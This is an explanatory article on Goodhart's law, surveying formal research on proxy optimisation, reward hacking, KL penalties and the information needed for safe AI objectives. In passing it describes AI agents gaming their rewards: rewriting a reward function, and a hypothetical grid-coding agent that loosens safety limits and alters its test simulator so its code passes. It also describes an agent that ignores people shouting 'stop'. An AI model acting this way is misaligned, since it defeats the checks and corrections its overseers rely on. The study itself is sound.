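Suppose a school board will adopt whichever textbook produces the best scores in a trial. A publisher offers a dozen books and profits most from one that commits schools to buying the publisher's software. The publisher knows how the board will choose, so it puts drills for the trial's test in that book alone. That book gets the highest scores, and the board adopts it.

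Manheim and Garrabrant name this pattern after Campbell's law. In their model, the regulator's metric equals the regulator's goal plus some irrelevant quantity X, which here is drilling. The agent favours options that score high on both X and its own goal. X and the agent's goal may have been unrelated at first, but they become correlated among the options that score highest on the regulator's metric. By selecting for high scores, the board therefore also selects for what the publisher wants, even though it never offered the publisher a reward for high scores.

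When the regulator does offer a reward, the result can be a *cobra effect*. In the usual story, British officials in colonial Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. When the officials cancelled the scheme, the breeders released their snakes, and Delhi ended up with more cobras than before. According to The Juggernaut's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, the German economist Horst Siebert coined the term in a 2001 book, and there is little evidence that the story is true. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls it apocryphal. The story illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence that bounties backfire.

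In the model, the bounty adds the regulator's metric to the agent's own goals. The agent then looks for a cause of the metric that the regulator ignored because it had never varied. Before the bounty, dead cobras came from hunting, and nobody had a reason to breed them. For the contractors in Texarkana, the ignored cause was teaching the answers to particular test items.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a "non-causal" cobra effect, in which the agent only selects among options. If a board pays teachers a bonus for high scores, an honest teacher may try far more schemes than before. The bonus has then increased the optimisation pressure, which leads to an extremal failure.

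Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so they did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments. They warned that their results might stop applying once models became capable enough. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, have since trained models in 72 simulated systems of rules. The models learned strategies that comply with the rules but defeat their purpose.

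The obvious defence is secrecy. A board can write the test after teaching has finished, or draw questions at random from a very large pool, so that the easiest way to prepare is to teach the subject. This works only while the agents cannot predict or discover the measure, so it is a poor defence against an agent cleverer than the regulator. Reducing noise, avoiding extreme scores and protecting the records also help, because an adversary can exploit any gap between U and V.

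### Disputes about the categories

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't an example of Goodhart's law at all. Height is an imperfect guide to skill at basketball, so a team that recruits by height will miss the best player. But if a seven-foot player is still better on average than a shorter one, height is as good a guide as it ever was, and everybody already knew that an imperfect measure gives imperfect results. The post suggests reserving the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

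The objection is largely right. In the normal model, each extra point of U is worth half a point of V on average, both among ordinary schools and among the very best. The post mentions, but sets aside, that the correlation between U and V drops from 0.71 across all schools to about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because those schools' scores are so close together. For a board that has already shortlisted the top 1%, the score has become a worse guide, much as Strathern said of examinations. Even so, the shortlisted schools are better on average than schools as a whole, and using the score has done no harm.

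According to the same post, "adversarial" covers too much, since it would include both a manager who inflates earnings and a badly drafted tax that discourages people from earning slightly more. In a reply below the post, Manheim agreed that this category was less clear than the others. He also said that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" describes who causes a failure, while the other three labels describe how it happens, and one case can easily fit two labels. The Texarkana contractors, for example, were adversaries who intervened on an intermediary.

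Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed", because nobody had stated the original laws formally. In Goodhart's own example, banks and borrowers rearranged their business in response to a control, which is closest to the adversarial kind. Goodhart's law now also covers an honest board that picks a school whose good results were due to luck. Readers therefore cannot take evidence for one kind as evidence for the others.

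*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, by Mateusz, proposes a different scheme, developed at the research group Convergence Analysis. It treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about cause and effect. The regulator may be wrong about structure (which things affect which), about the shape of an effect, or about how chance enters. It classes causal failures as mistakes about structure, extremal failures as mistakes about shape, and adversarial failures as cases in which the world changed between learning and acting. This scheme is tidier because all the categories use the same vocabulary, but it is less useful for judging whether a regulator should worry about its own search or about other people. A school board needs to know that before it decides whether to keep its test secret.

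Sources also differ on which category wireheading belongs to. Metric manipulation is the variant closest to wireheading, because it changes the score at the point where somebody produces or records it. Krakovna and Kumar accordingly class reward tampering as causal Goodhart. In their example, an agent in a simulated environment should deliver diamonds but can rewrite its reward function so that rocks count too. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* tentatively puts wireheading under adversarial Goodhart instead, as a case where an agent finds it easier to deceive the person it works for than to achieve the goal.

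The disagreement is about whom to count as the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about the teacher who changes marks. The case is causal if the teacher is the regulator and adversarial if the teacher answers to a board. Either way, a more accurate test would not help, because a teacher with access to the records could alter its marks just as easily.

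## When optimising a proxy stops helping or does harm

When school quality and the error in test scores both follow normal curves, a school board that selects harder by test score keeps finding better schools. Under other conditions, harder selection gains nothing, or loses what milder selection had gained. Researchers have proved several theorems about which conditions matter, using two main models. In one, the score is the true goal plus an error, U = V + X. In the other, the score measures some things accurately and leaves others out.

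### Thin and thick tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the first model by checking whether U and V are still correlated among the options with the highest U. They call it *weak* Goodhart when the correlation there falls to about zero, so further optimisation is useless, and *strong* Goodhart when it becomes negative, so further optimisation does harm. When V and the error X are independent, the result depends largely on the tail of X, meaning how fast the probability of an error above x shrinks as x grows.

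Let V be the share of the syllabus that a school's pupils have mastered, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across schools, and let the error in the score average 0.15. If the error follows an exponential curve, each extra 0.1 of error roughly halves its probability. Schools that score above 1 then have an average V of about 0.85, and so do schools that score above 2 or above 5. The board therefore gains nothing by raising the bar above 1, an effect called weak Goodhart. It happens because the amount by which a school clears the bar has the same distribution whatever its V, so among the schools that clear it, a higher score gives no further information about V.

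Suppose the error instead follows a power law, with a minimum of 0.1, in which doubling an error divides the probability of exceeding it by eight. The average error is still 0.15. At first the board does better than before, and average V peaks at about 0.92 with a bar just under 1.1. But average V falls to 0.67 with a bar of 2 and to 0.52 with a bar of 11. As the bar rises, it tends towards 0.5, the average of all schools, so a board that selects hard enough does hardly better than one that picks a school at random.

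The correlation turns negative because schools that need a larger power-law error to clear the bar tend to overshoot it by more. To clear a bar of 2, a school with V = 1 needs an error above 1 and has an expected score of 2.5 if it succeeds. A school with V = 0 needs an error above 2 and has an expected score of 3 if it succeeds. Bad schools clear the bar less often but score higher on average when they do, so among the schools that clear it, a higher score suggests a worse school.

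A thick-tailed error is less of a problem if the goal has an even thicker tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal V and the error X both follow power laws and V has the thicker tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers tends to 1, because the highest scores come mostly from very high V. If X has the thicker tail, the correlation becomes negative.

They also suggest a rule of thumb that, if U and V have a correlation of ρ across all options, keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9 that share is about 48%, and with 0.99 it is about 14%. The rule is rough. In the power-law example, the correlation is about 0.96 and the rule gives 30%, yet average V keeps rising until the board keeps only about the top 7%. Still, a high correlation across all schools is weak evidence that U and V are closely related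 among the few at the top.

### What a KL penalty can limit

Training an assistant changes its *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses its answers, rather than picking from a list of finished answers. A KL penalty discourages large changes to the policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty may not protect V if the error is heavy-tailed. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

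For an example, let V follow a standard normal curve and let X follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This distribution has a bell shape in the middle, but its tail is close to a power law. Far out, its density is roughly proportional to 1/x⁴. An answer of quality V needs an error of u − V to score u, and for a large u that error is likelier than an error of u by a factor of about 1 + 4V/u. Weighting each V by this factor gives

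E[V | U = u] ≈ 4/u.

Expected V peaks at about 1 when the score is a little over 3, then falls to about 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at 100. If the error were normal with the same variance, expected V would be 2.5 at a score of 10 and 25 at 100. About one answer in 900 scores above 10, and about one in 900,000 scores above 100. The best-scoring answer out of a million is therefore probably an ordinary answer with a very large error.

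The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Imagine that training leaves the assistant's behaviour almost unchanged but makes answers above some very high score more common. If their share rises from q to p, the divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Each policy in the table has an average U of about 15, and none raises average V by more than 0.01.

| Score that counts as very high | Share of such answers after training | Share before training | KL divergence |
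|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1 in 900,000 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 900 billion | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1 in 900 quadrillion | 0.0003 |

When the errors are a hundred times larger, the assistant can reach the same average U by giving answers with these errors a hundredth as often. Such answers are also rarer to begin with, but rarity affects the divergence only through a logarithm, so the total divergence falls. With a normal error of the same variance, an average U of 15 would require a divergence of at least 28, and the policy that reached it with the least divergence would raise average V by 3.75.

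Kwa and colleagues prove the general result. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, then for any target reward and any nonzero limit on KL divergence, some policy reaches the target within the limit. When V is light-tailed, such a policy can leave V no better than before training. The theorem covers language models that receive a reward for the finished text. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although V only returns to its starting level.

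The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. The policies in the table with the lowest divergence are also the hardest to find, since an assistant that gives a certain answer once in 900 quadrillion attempts will hardly ever give it during training. A process that moves step by step towards higher scores could still find them, but only if the intermediate answers also score well. Kwa and colleagues accept that the result depends on how training proceeds. Under an ordinary penalty, they think it is more likely that U and the divergence both grow large, in which case V might grow too.

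They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence, which some engineers use instead. In their informal argument, the assistant can vary the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large the errors are. Once it reaches the cap, it can still raise U by exploiting larger errors, but it must reduce divergence elsewhere to compensate. Reducing the quality of its normal answers lowers U less than exploiting errors less often, so they expect V to end up near its starting level.

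If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, then V rises without limit as engineers weaken the penalty. A company could therefore try to make the reward light-tailed, for example by capping it. This is sensible when extreme rewards are probably errors, but it does harm when they are real. For example, a trading program whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss gets the same reward whether it loses a lot or everything.

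Strictly speaking, real reward models cannot have heavy-tailed errors, because a model that accepts texts of limited length can give only finitely many scores. Their scores could still behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach, and only testing can show whether they do. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 random strings, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

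They also searched for inputs that Starling would score unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. This is a small gain for a large divergence, the opposite of what the heavy-tailed theorem describes. But both models were small, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The tests are some evidence about open reward models of that period, but little about larger or later ones.

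### When the error depends on the goal

The tests don't explain why the true score eventually fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, since more optimisation should keep raising V if errors are light-tailed and independent of V. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in reward models depend on V, perhaps because the features that inflate the score also make answers worse. Better searches might also find heavy tails, or the models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

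In one example from the paper, dependence between the error and the true value V is enough to stop the improvement. V is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It averages zero at every level of V and has a light tail. But a score of 10 almost always comes from a mediocre answer, with V between −1 and 1, and a large error, because an answer with no error would need a V ten standard deviations above average. The paper says that expected V tends to 0 as the required score rises. This seems to be a mistake, since the highest scores favour mediocre answers with V close to 1, which makes the limit 1. With either limit, raising the required score eventually stops increasing expected V.

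Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more systematically. If V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, and the optimiser keeps only options with U above a high threshold m, then

E[V | U > m] ≈ m · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X)),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The top of the fraction is the covariance between V and U. In the normal case, then, a proxy that has a positive correlation with the goal at the start goes on raising the goal however hard anyone optimises it. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than X, which guarantees such a correlation. The correlation among the top scorers still falls to zero, so they call this *benign* Goodhart.

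In this case, dependence between V and X changes only how fast expected V rises with the threshold. If V has a variance of 1, X has a variance of 0.5 and the two are independent, each extra point on the threshold adds about 0.67 to expected V. A covariance of 0.3 lowers this to 0.62. A covariance of −0.3 raises it to 0.78, because errors then tend to count against good options, so an option needs a higher V to reach the same score.

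In their heavy-tailed case, dependence between the error and V makes the result much worse. V has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, while the error follows a power law overall and tends to be larger when V is lower. At high thresholds m, expected V falls towards 0 roughly in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. If the smallest possible error is 1, expected V at a threshold of 100 is about 0.0001 for b = 3 and about 0.000001 for b = 4. If the same kind of error had been independent of V, expected V would have returned to its average of 1 instead.

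So the thinner tail does more harm here, contrary to the usual rule. Majka and El-Mhamdi chose this dependence as an illustration, and nobody has shown that reward models behave this way. But the example shows that to tell whether optimising a proxy will do harm, one has to know which options have the large errors as well as how heavy the tail of the error is.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also changed the definitions. They call Goodhart strong only if the goal's value falls to its minimum, and weak if it stays below some level short of its maximum. The schools with power-law errors, whose average V returned to 0.5, show strong Goodhart by the 2024 definition and weak Goodhart by the 2025 one.

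If V has no minimum, optimising the proxy can make expected V fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where this happens. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is thicker where V is lower. As the optimiser selects for higher scores, it increasingly picks options from where the tail is thickest. A designer who checked only the average and variance of the errors would notice nothing wrong.

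They also simulated one way such dependence might arise. A recommendation algorithm shows a user a series of items, asks after each one whether the next should be higher or lower on some scale, and adjusts. The user's stated preference drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The designers know the user's original preference but underestimate the drift. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best candidate by the true goal scored 56,539 on that goal, while the best by the designers' measure scored 61,099 on that measure and only 986 on the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this as strong evidence about real platforms, but underestimating the drift is a believable mistake, because historical data would not show how a new algorithm changes its users.

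### Features that the proxy leaves out

In the models so far, the optimiser selects options whose errors happen to be large. It can also reduce V directly by taking resources away from whatever the proxy omits. For example, a school that cuts music to make room for test practice ends up with worse music even without an unlucky error.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features, and the designer wants more of every one. Each feature uses some of a limited supply of resources and has a lowest possible value. The proxy includes only some of the features and rises with each of those. The paper proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. Otherwise the optimiser could still raise the proxy by reducing an omitted feature and using the freed resources to increase an included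 one.

One of their examples is a platform whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best mix has 5 of each, for a true utility of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no quantity can fall below zero, optimisation ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a true utility of about 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rose at first and then fell, whichever two features the proxy included.

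Driving the features a proxy omits to their minimum isn't always a mistake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that the result "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, whose sum can be at most 5. The true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Optimising the proxy leads to x = 0 and y = 5, which is also the best state by the true utility, because each unit of resources adds twice as much utility when spent on y as when spent on x.

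To show when minimising features does harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the states that resources would allow if features had no lowest possible values. Compactness requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of these states with at least that much utility is closed and bounded. This holds, for instance, if each feature becomes less valuable relative to the resources it uses as it grows, in a sense they make precise. They prove that Compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

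Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. His main example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can go below zero. Resources allow any state with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Optimising the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), where the total is 4.25.

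The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimising the proxy will leave things worse than they are now. The theorem guarantees a loss only if beauty can fall far enough, and here it can't fall below zero.

The total ends only slightly higher from (2, 2) because a larger gain is mostly lost along the way. An optimiser could first use the spare resources to raise happiness to 4 while beauty stays at 2, for a total of 6. Raising happiness further means cutting beauty, and gaining the last quarter of a point of happiness removes both remaining points of beauty. From (3, 3), the total can reach about 6.58 before it falls. Comparing only the start and end would make the proxy look like a modest success from (2, 2) and a failure from (3, 3), but in both cases the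 optimiser should have stopped much earlier.

Compactness is too strong because it rules out any true utility with a worst possible level. Suppose we replace x + y with a function that ranks all states in the same order but only takes values between 0 and 1. Every state that resources allow has a utility above 0, so the set of states above that level is unbounded and Compactness fails. Yet the optimiser does what it did before, and everyone still prefers the same states. Whether optimising a proxy is a mistake shouldn't depend on such a relabelling.

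Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance**: in every best attainable state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance**: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every attainable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Together with the theorem about omitted features, Minimal Balance implies that fully optimising the proxy misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it leads to a state worse than the starting point. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either start because the best state contains beauty. Actual Balance fails from (2, 2) but holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty has a total above 4.25.

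Neth also measures the failure in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best state and the one that proxy optimisation reaches, here about 2.40. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap between the starting point and the final state, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Ideal proxy loss shows how much utility is worth giving up for a better measure. Measuring and optimising true utility is better than optimising happiness alone if doing so uses up less than 2.40 units of utility.

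These conditions are easier to accept than Compactness. A department that counts publications probably does better now than it would if all its papers were worthless, however many it published. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it is the assumption that things would be worse with the omitted feature at its minimum. The theorem about omitted features has to show that optimisation would push the feature to that minimum, and it depends on every omitted feature competing with the proxy for resources. In practice, some omitted features help the proxy. Exhausted pupils score badly, for example, so even a school that cares only about scores has a reason to protect some of its pupils' sleep.

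The theorem also assumes that the optimiser can control all the features and has unlimited time. Neth points out that the results apply to the long run and don't establish how quickly the harm occurs. Stopping early or revising the proxy could therefore avoid the harm if someone notices the problem in time.

### Why almost no proxy is safe for every policy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines what it would take for a proxy to be safe however hard anyone optimises it. A proxy and a true goal are *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. If no such pair of policies exists, they are *unhackable*, and no increase in the proxy can reduce the true goal.

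Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, provided that the robot cleans each room either with certainty or not at all, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is worth more to the owner.

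The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic if a coin lands heads and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first is worth 0.5 to the owner on average, and the second is worth 1. But the first scores 0.5 on average under the proxy and the second scores 0, so the worse policy gets the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable (raising it never lowers the true goal) only if it ranks policies exactly as the true goal does, or if the proxy or the true goal rates every policy equally. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. We can picture each policy as a point on a map, with these frequencies as its coordinates. The proxy and the true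 goal are then like two tilted planes above the map. If the planes tilt in even slightly different directions, some step goes up one and down the other. From some policies, a small step in any direction leads to another policy, so there must be a pair of policies that the proxy and the true goal rank in opposite orders.

The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, because the policies within some small margin of the highest proxy score still leave room for a step in every direction. The same is true of policies that are nearly deterministic.

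The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the worst reversal barely reduces performance on the true goal, or if no training process would ever find it. Policies that do well by the true goal and badly by the proxy also make the proxy hackable. An example is a dishwashing robot that solves climate change but leaves the plates dirty, though there is no need to worry that training a robot to wash dishes will produce this behaviour. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

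Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a narrower definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), partly because it is hard to say what makes a proxy good. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy must first be correlated with the true goal under some reference policy, such as the assistant before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse by the true goal than the reference policy does. Neth's actual proxy loss makes the same comparison. Only the starting point and the result of full optimisation are compared, so small reversals along the way don't count and the answer can depend on the starting point.

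The theorem of Skalse and colleagues has an exception for finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight choices of rooms when it doesn't act at random. They claimed in 2022 that if such a set contains at least two policies that behave differently, every true goal has an unhackable proxy that differs from it and doesn't rank all policies equally. But two policies aren't enough, because a proxy can only rank them as the true goal does, reverse that ranking or rank them equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the points on the map do not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that rely on an imperfect model of the world, but without a matching exception for finite sets.

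Even where the exception applies, it is little practical help to a designer. The proof starts from the true goal and gradually changes the rewards until two policies that the goal ranks differently become tied. To build a safe proxy this way, the designer would already need to have specified the true goal precisely enough to calculate with, and would then have little need for a proxy.

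## Whether more capable optimisers produce worse outcomes

A slightly wrong proxy may do no harm while the optimiser is weak, because a weak optimiser seldom comes across the options where the error matters. Some researchers argue that a much stronger optimiser would turn the same error into a disaster. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The objective that people give a powerful agent differs somewhere from what they want.
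2. A more capable agent can bring about more outcomes, including some that nobody thought of.
3. Where the proxy U is highest, it tends to overstate the true goal V by a lot.
4. Some of those outcomes are disastrous and not just disappointing.
5. Nobody stops the agent or corrects its objective in time.

Hardly anyone disputes that stated objectives are imperfect, and being able to bring about more outcomes is much of what "capable" means. People disagree mostly about whether high scores are misleading, how bad the results would be, and whether humans could step in.

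### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* named the tendency of high scores to be overstated. It combined Goodhart's law with the *optimizer's curse*, a result from decision analysis. Suppose an agent estimates the value of every available action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest of many is probably too high, just as the winner of an auction has probably overpaid.

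In the entry's example, five actions are each worth $10, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by $2. Another five each lose $20, but the agent's estimates of those are typically off by $100. If the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it will choose a losing one about 90% of the time, because it usually overestimates at least one of them by enough to rank it first. With fifty actions of each kind, it will almost certainly choose a losing one. The wider search therefore makes the outcome worse on average, but the loss never exceeds $20, however many actions the agent considers.

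An agent in this position looks for very high values of U, where U is unusually likely to overestimate V, even though the agent is not trying to reduce V.

Yudkowsky argues that having the agent treat U as an estimate and keep improving it is only a partial remedy, because the designers must still define what it is estimating, which he calls T. Learning brings U closer to T, but it doesn't help where T differs from V. Suppose the designers define T by a formula about what human brains want. While the agent knows little about brains, it treats people's behaviour as evidence and pays attention when they shout "stop". Later it scans a brain in detail and calculates that, by the formula, people want heroin most. It is now certain about T, so it learns nothing from the shouting.

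Greater capability could make things worse, because the agent's uncertainty protected people only while the agent was ignorant. Making the uncertainty permanent creates other problems. If no evidence could change the agent's estimate of T, it would have no reason to stop when told to. If it avoided everything that might conceivably be bad, it might never act, and the designers would be tempted to switch off its caution in cases that looked safe.

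Yudkowsky admits that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. An imperfect U isn't enough to cause it, since the option with the highest U is still the best choice in the normal case from the previous section. He also points out that the best outcome by V can score fairly well on U, while the best outcome by U is worthless by V. For example, an agent that maximised happiness would produce more smiles than usual, though only a minute fraction of the possible number. An agent that maximised smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, which contain no happiness.

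A comment below the entry connects the curse with *adversarial examples*, inputs adjusted until a model evaluates them incorrectly. These are easiest to find when the input has many parts to adjust, as an image or a plan for the whole economy does. The results on thick-tailed errors and omitted features in the previous section describe other cases where the curse does harm. Outside such cases, a powerful agent's results could fall short of its estimates, as the curse predicts, and still be very good.

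### Random behaviour and a wrong goal pursued well

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more precise reason to expect disaster. It compares two agents that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random. The other understands the world perfectly and maximises a randomly chosen objective.

A humanoid robot that behaves at random because its neural network is untrained will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world to achieve it, and very few arrangements of the world are good for people. Suppose that only one attainable outcome in 1,000 is good for people, but 90% of policies lead to a good outcome because most policies change hardly anything. An agent that picks a policy at random gets a good outcome 90% of the time, while an agent that picks an outcome for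 reasons unrelated to people, and then finds a policy that reaches it, gets a good one 0.1% of the time.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when its code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the limits, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. A real fault could then cause a catastrophic blackout. An agent that made random edits would struggle to get any of them accepted.

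The company could forbid changes to the safety limits once it knew about this trick. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch any particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their example assumes that nobody reviews changes to the safety limits, though a careful grid operator probably would.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

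To find out how much designers would have to convey about their preferences, Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit. They write r\* for the true goal and r̂ for the proxy, and each gives every outcome a number. For r\*, the number lies between −1 and 1. If an agent that perfectly maximises r̂ is to reach an average true reward of at least V†, then, under assumptions discussed below,

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/α) · KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

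The symbols have these meanings:

- **I(r\*; r̂)** is the mutual information between the true goal and the proxy, in bits. If the agent builds r̂ from a message of fixed length, the message must have at least this many bits.
- **α** is the attainability. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which an agent that knew its environment could bring that outcome about, and average this over the environments it might face. The largest such average for any outcome is α.
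- **V̄ and σ̄** are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a perfectly informed agent maximises the best objective that anyone could choose without information about r\* or the environment.
- **V†** is the safety threshold, below which Marklund and colleagues call the result catastrophic. It lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, the best average true reward from a policy that someone picks without any such information.
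- **Bern(p)** is a coin that lands heads with probability p. KL is the same divergence as before, with logarithms to base 2 so that the result is in bits.

Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01. The KL divergence is then 0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 2.33 billion bits about the true goal, or about 290 megabytes.

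The two factors are multiplied because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose there are a billion separate lists of outcomes, and the agent will be able to choose from only one of them. On every list, one outcome in a hundred is good. The agent will choose the outcome that r̂ ranks highest on the attainable list. Raising the chance that this outcome is good from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits, and information about one list doesn't help with another. The designers therefore need this information for all billion lists, although the agent will use only one.

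Whether 290 megabytes is a lot depends on how people supply it. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so raters would have to make at least 2.33 billion choices. At one a minute, that would take roughly 20,000 years of full-time work. But 290 megabytes would fit on a cheap memory stick, and language models already train on far more text than that, much of it about what people want. The bound is therefore not prohibitive at these values. It depends far more on attainability than on how rare good outcomes are:

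| V̄ + σ̄/2 | Attainability | Minimum information, with V† = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a billion | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion billion | 290 million gigabytes |

Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for their coding agent. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, because an outcome is a long record of requests, data and logs. They also suppose that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL factor depends on how hard it is to find *some* good outcome, which may take far less information than specifying a particular one. If one outcome in 1,000 is good, about ten bits are enough to pick out a good one. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte with V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. A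 value that small is conceivable if nearly all possible records are meaningless noise, but Marklund and colleagues don't estimate it.

### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Real preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday.

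In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues allow for this by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, but different groups remain independent. The result then depends on the attainability of a whole group, which is the chance that the agent could reach at least one outcome in it. They argue that grouping may hardly help, because if similar outcomes are attainable under the same circumstances, a group is no easier to reach than any of its members.

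Some important groups of futures are easy to reach. One is the group in which the coding agent changes nothing. Each exact future in it, with its own sequence of requests and sensor readings, is extremely improbable in advance, but the agent can always reach one of them by doing nothing. If people valued these futures about equally, the group would have an attainability of 1, and the bound would fall from 2.33 billion bits to 2.33 bits. An agent that does nothing is useless, but the bound is meant to show that even a safe objective takes a lot of information to specify, and here the designers could describe one in a sentence. How much more they would need to specify to get a useful agent depends on how far real preferences generalise, which Marklund and colleagues leave to future work.

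The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable. This is doubtful, since people largely learned what to value in the world where the agent will act. The theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes, so it doesn't apply to objectives that score actions directly, for instance by how closely each action resembles what a person would do. But an agent that imitates people is not much use for finding the first cure for a disease.

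The agent in the theorem knows its environment completely and finds the best possible policy. No trained system does that. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives three reasons: a model of limited size can't represent the ideal solution, its training data are only a sample, and training ends before it finds the best settings. Maier and colleagues think these limits make matters worse, although they may also keep an agent from reaching the extremes where U fails. For example, a model trained on photographs of insects may have learned to look for leaves. A trained agent might similarly become very good at pursuing something other than U. Its designers would then have to worry about the gap between U and what the agent pursues, as well as the gap between U and what they want.

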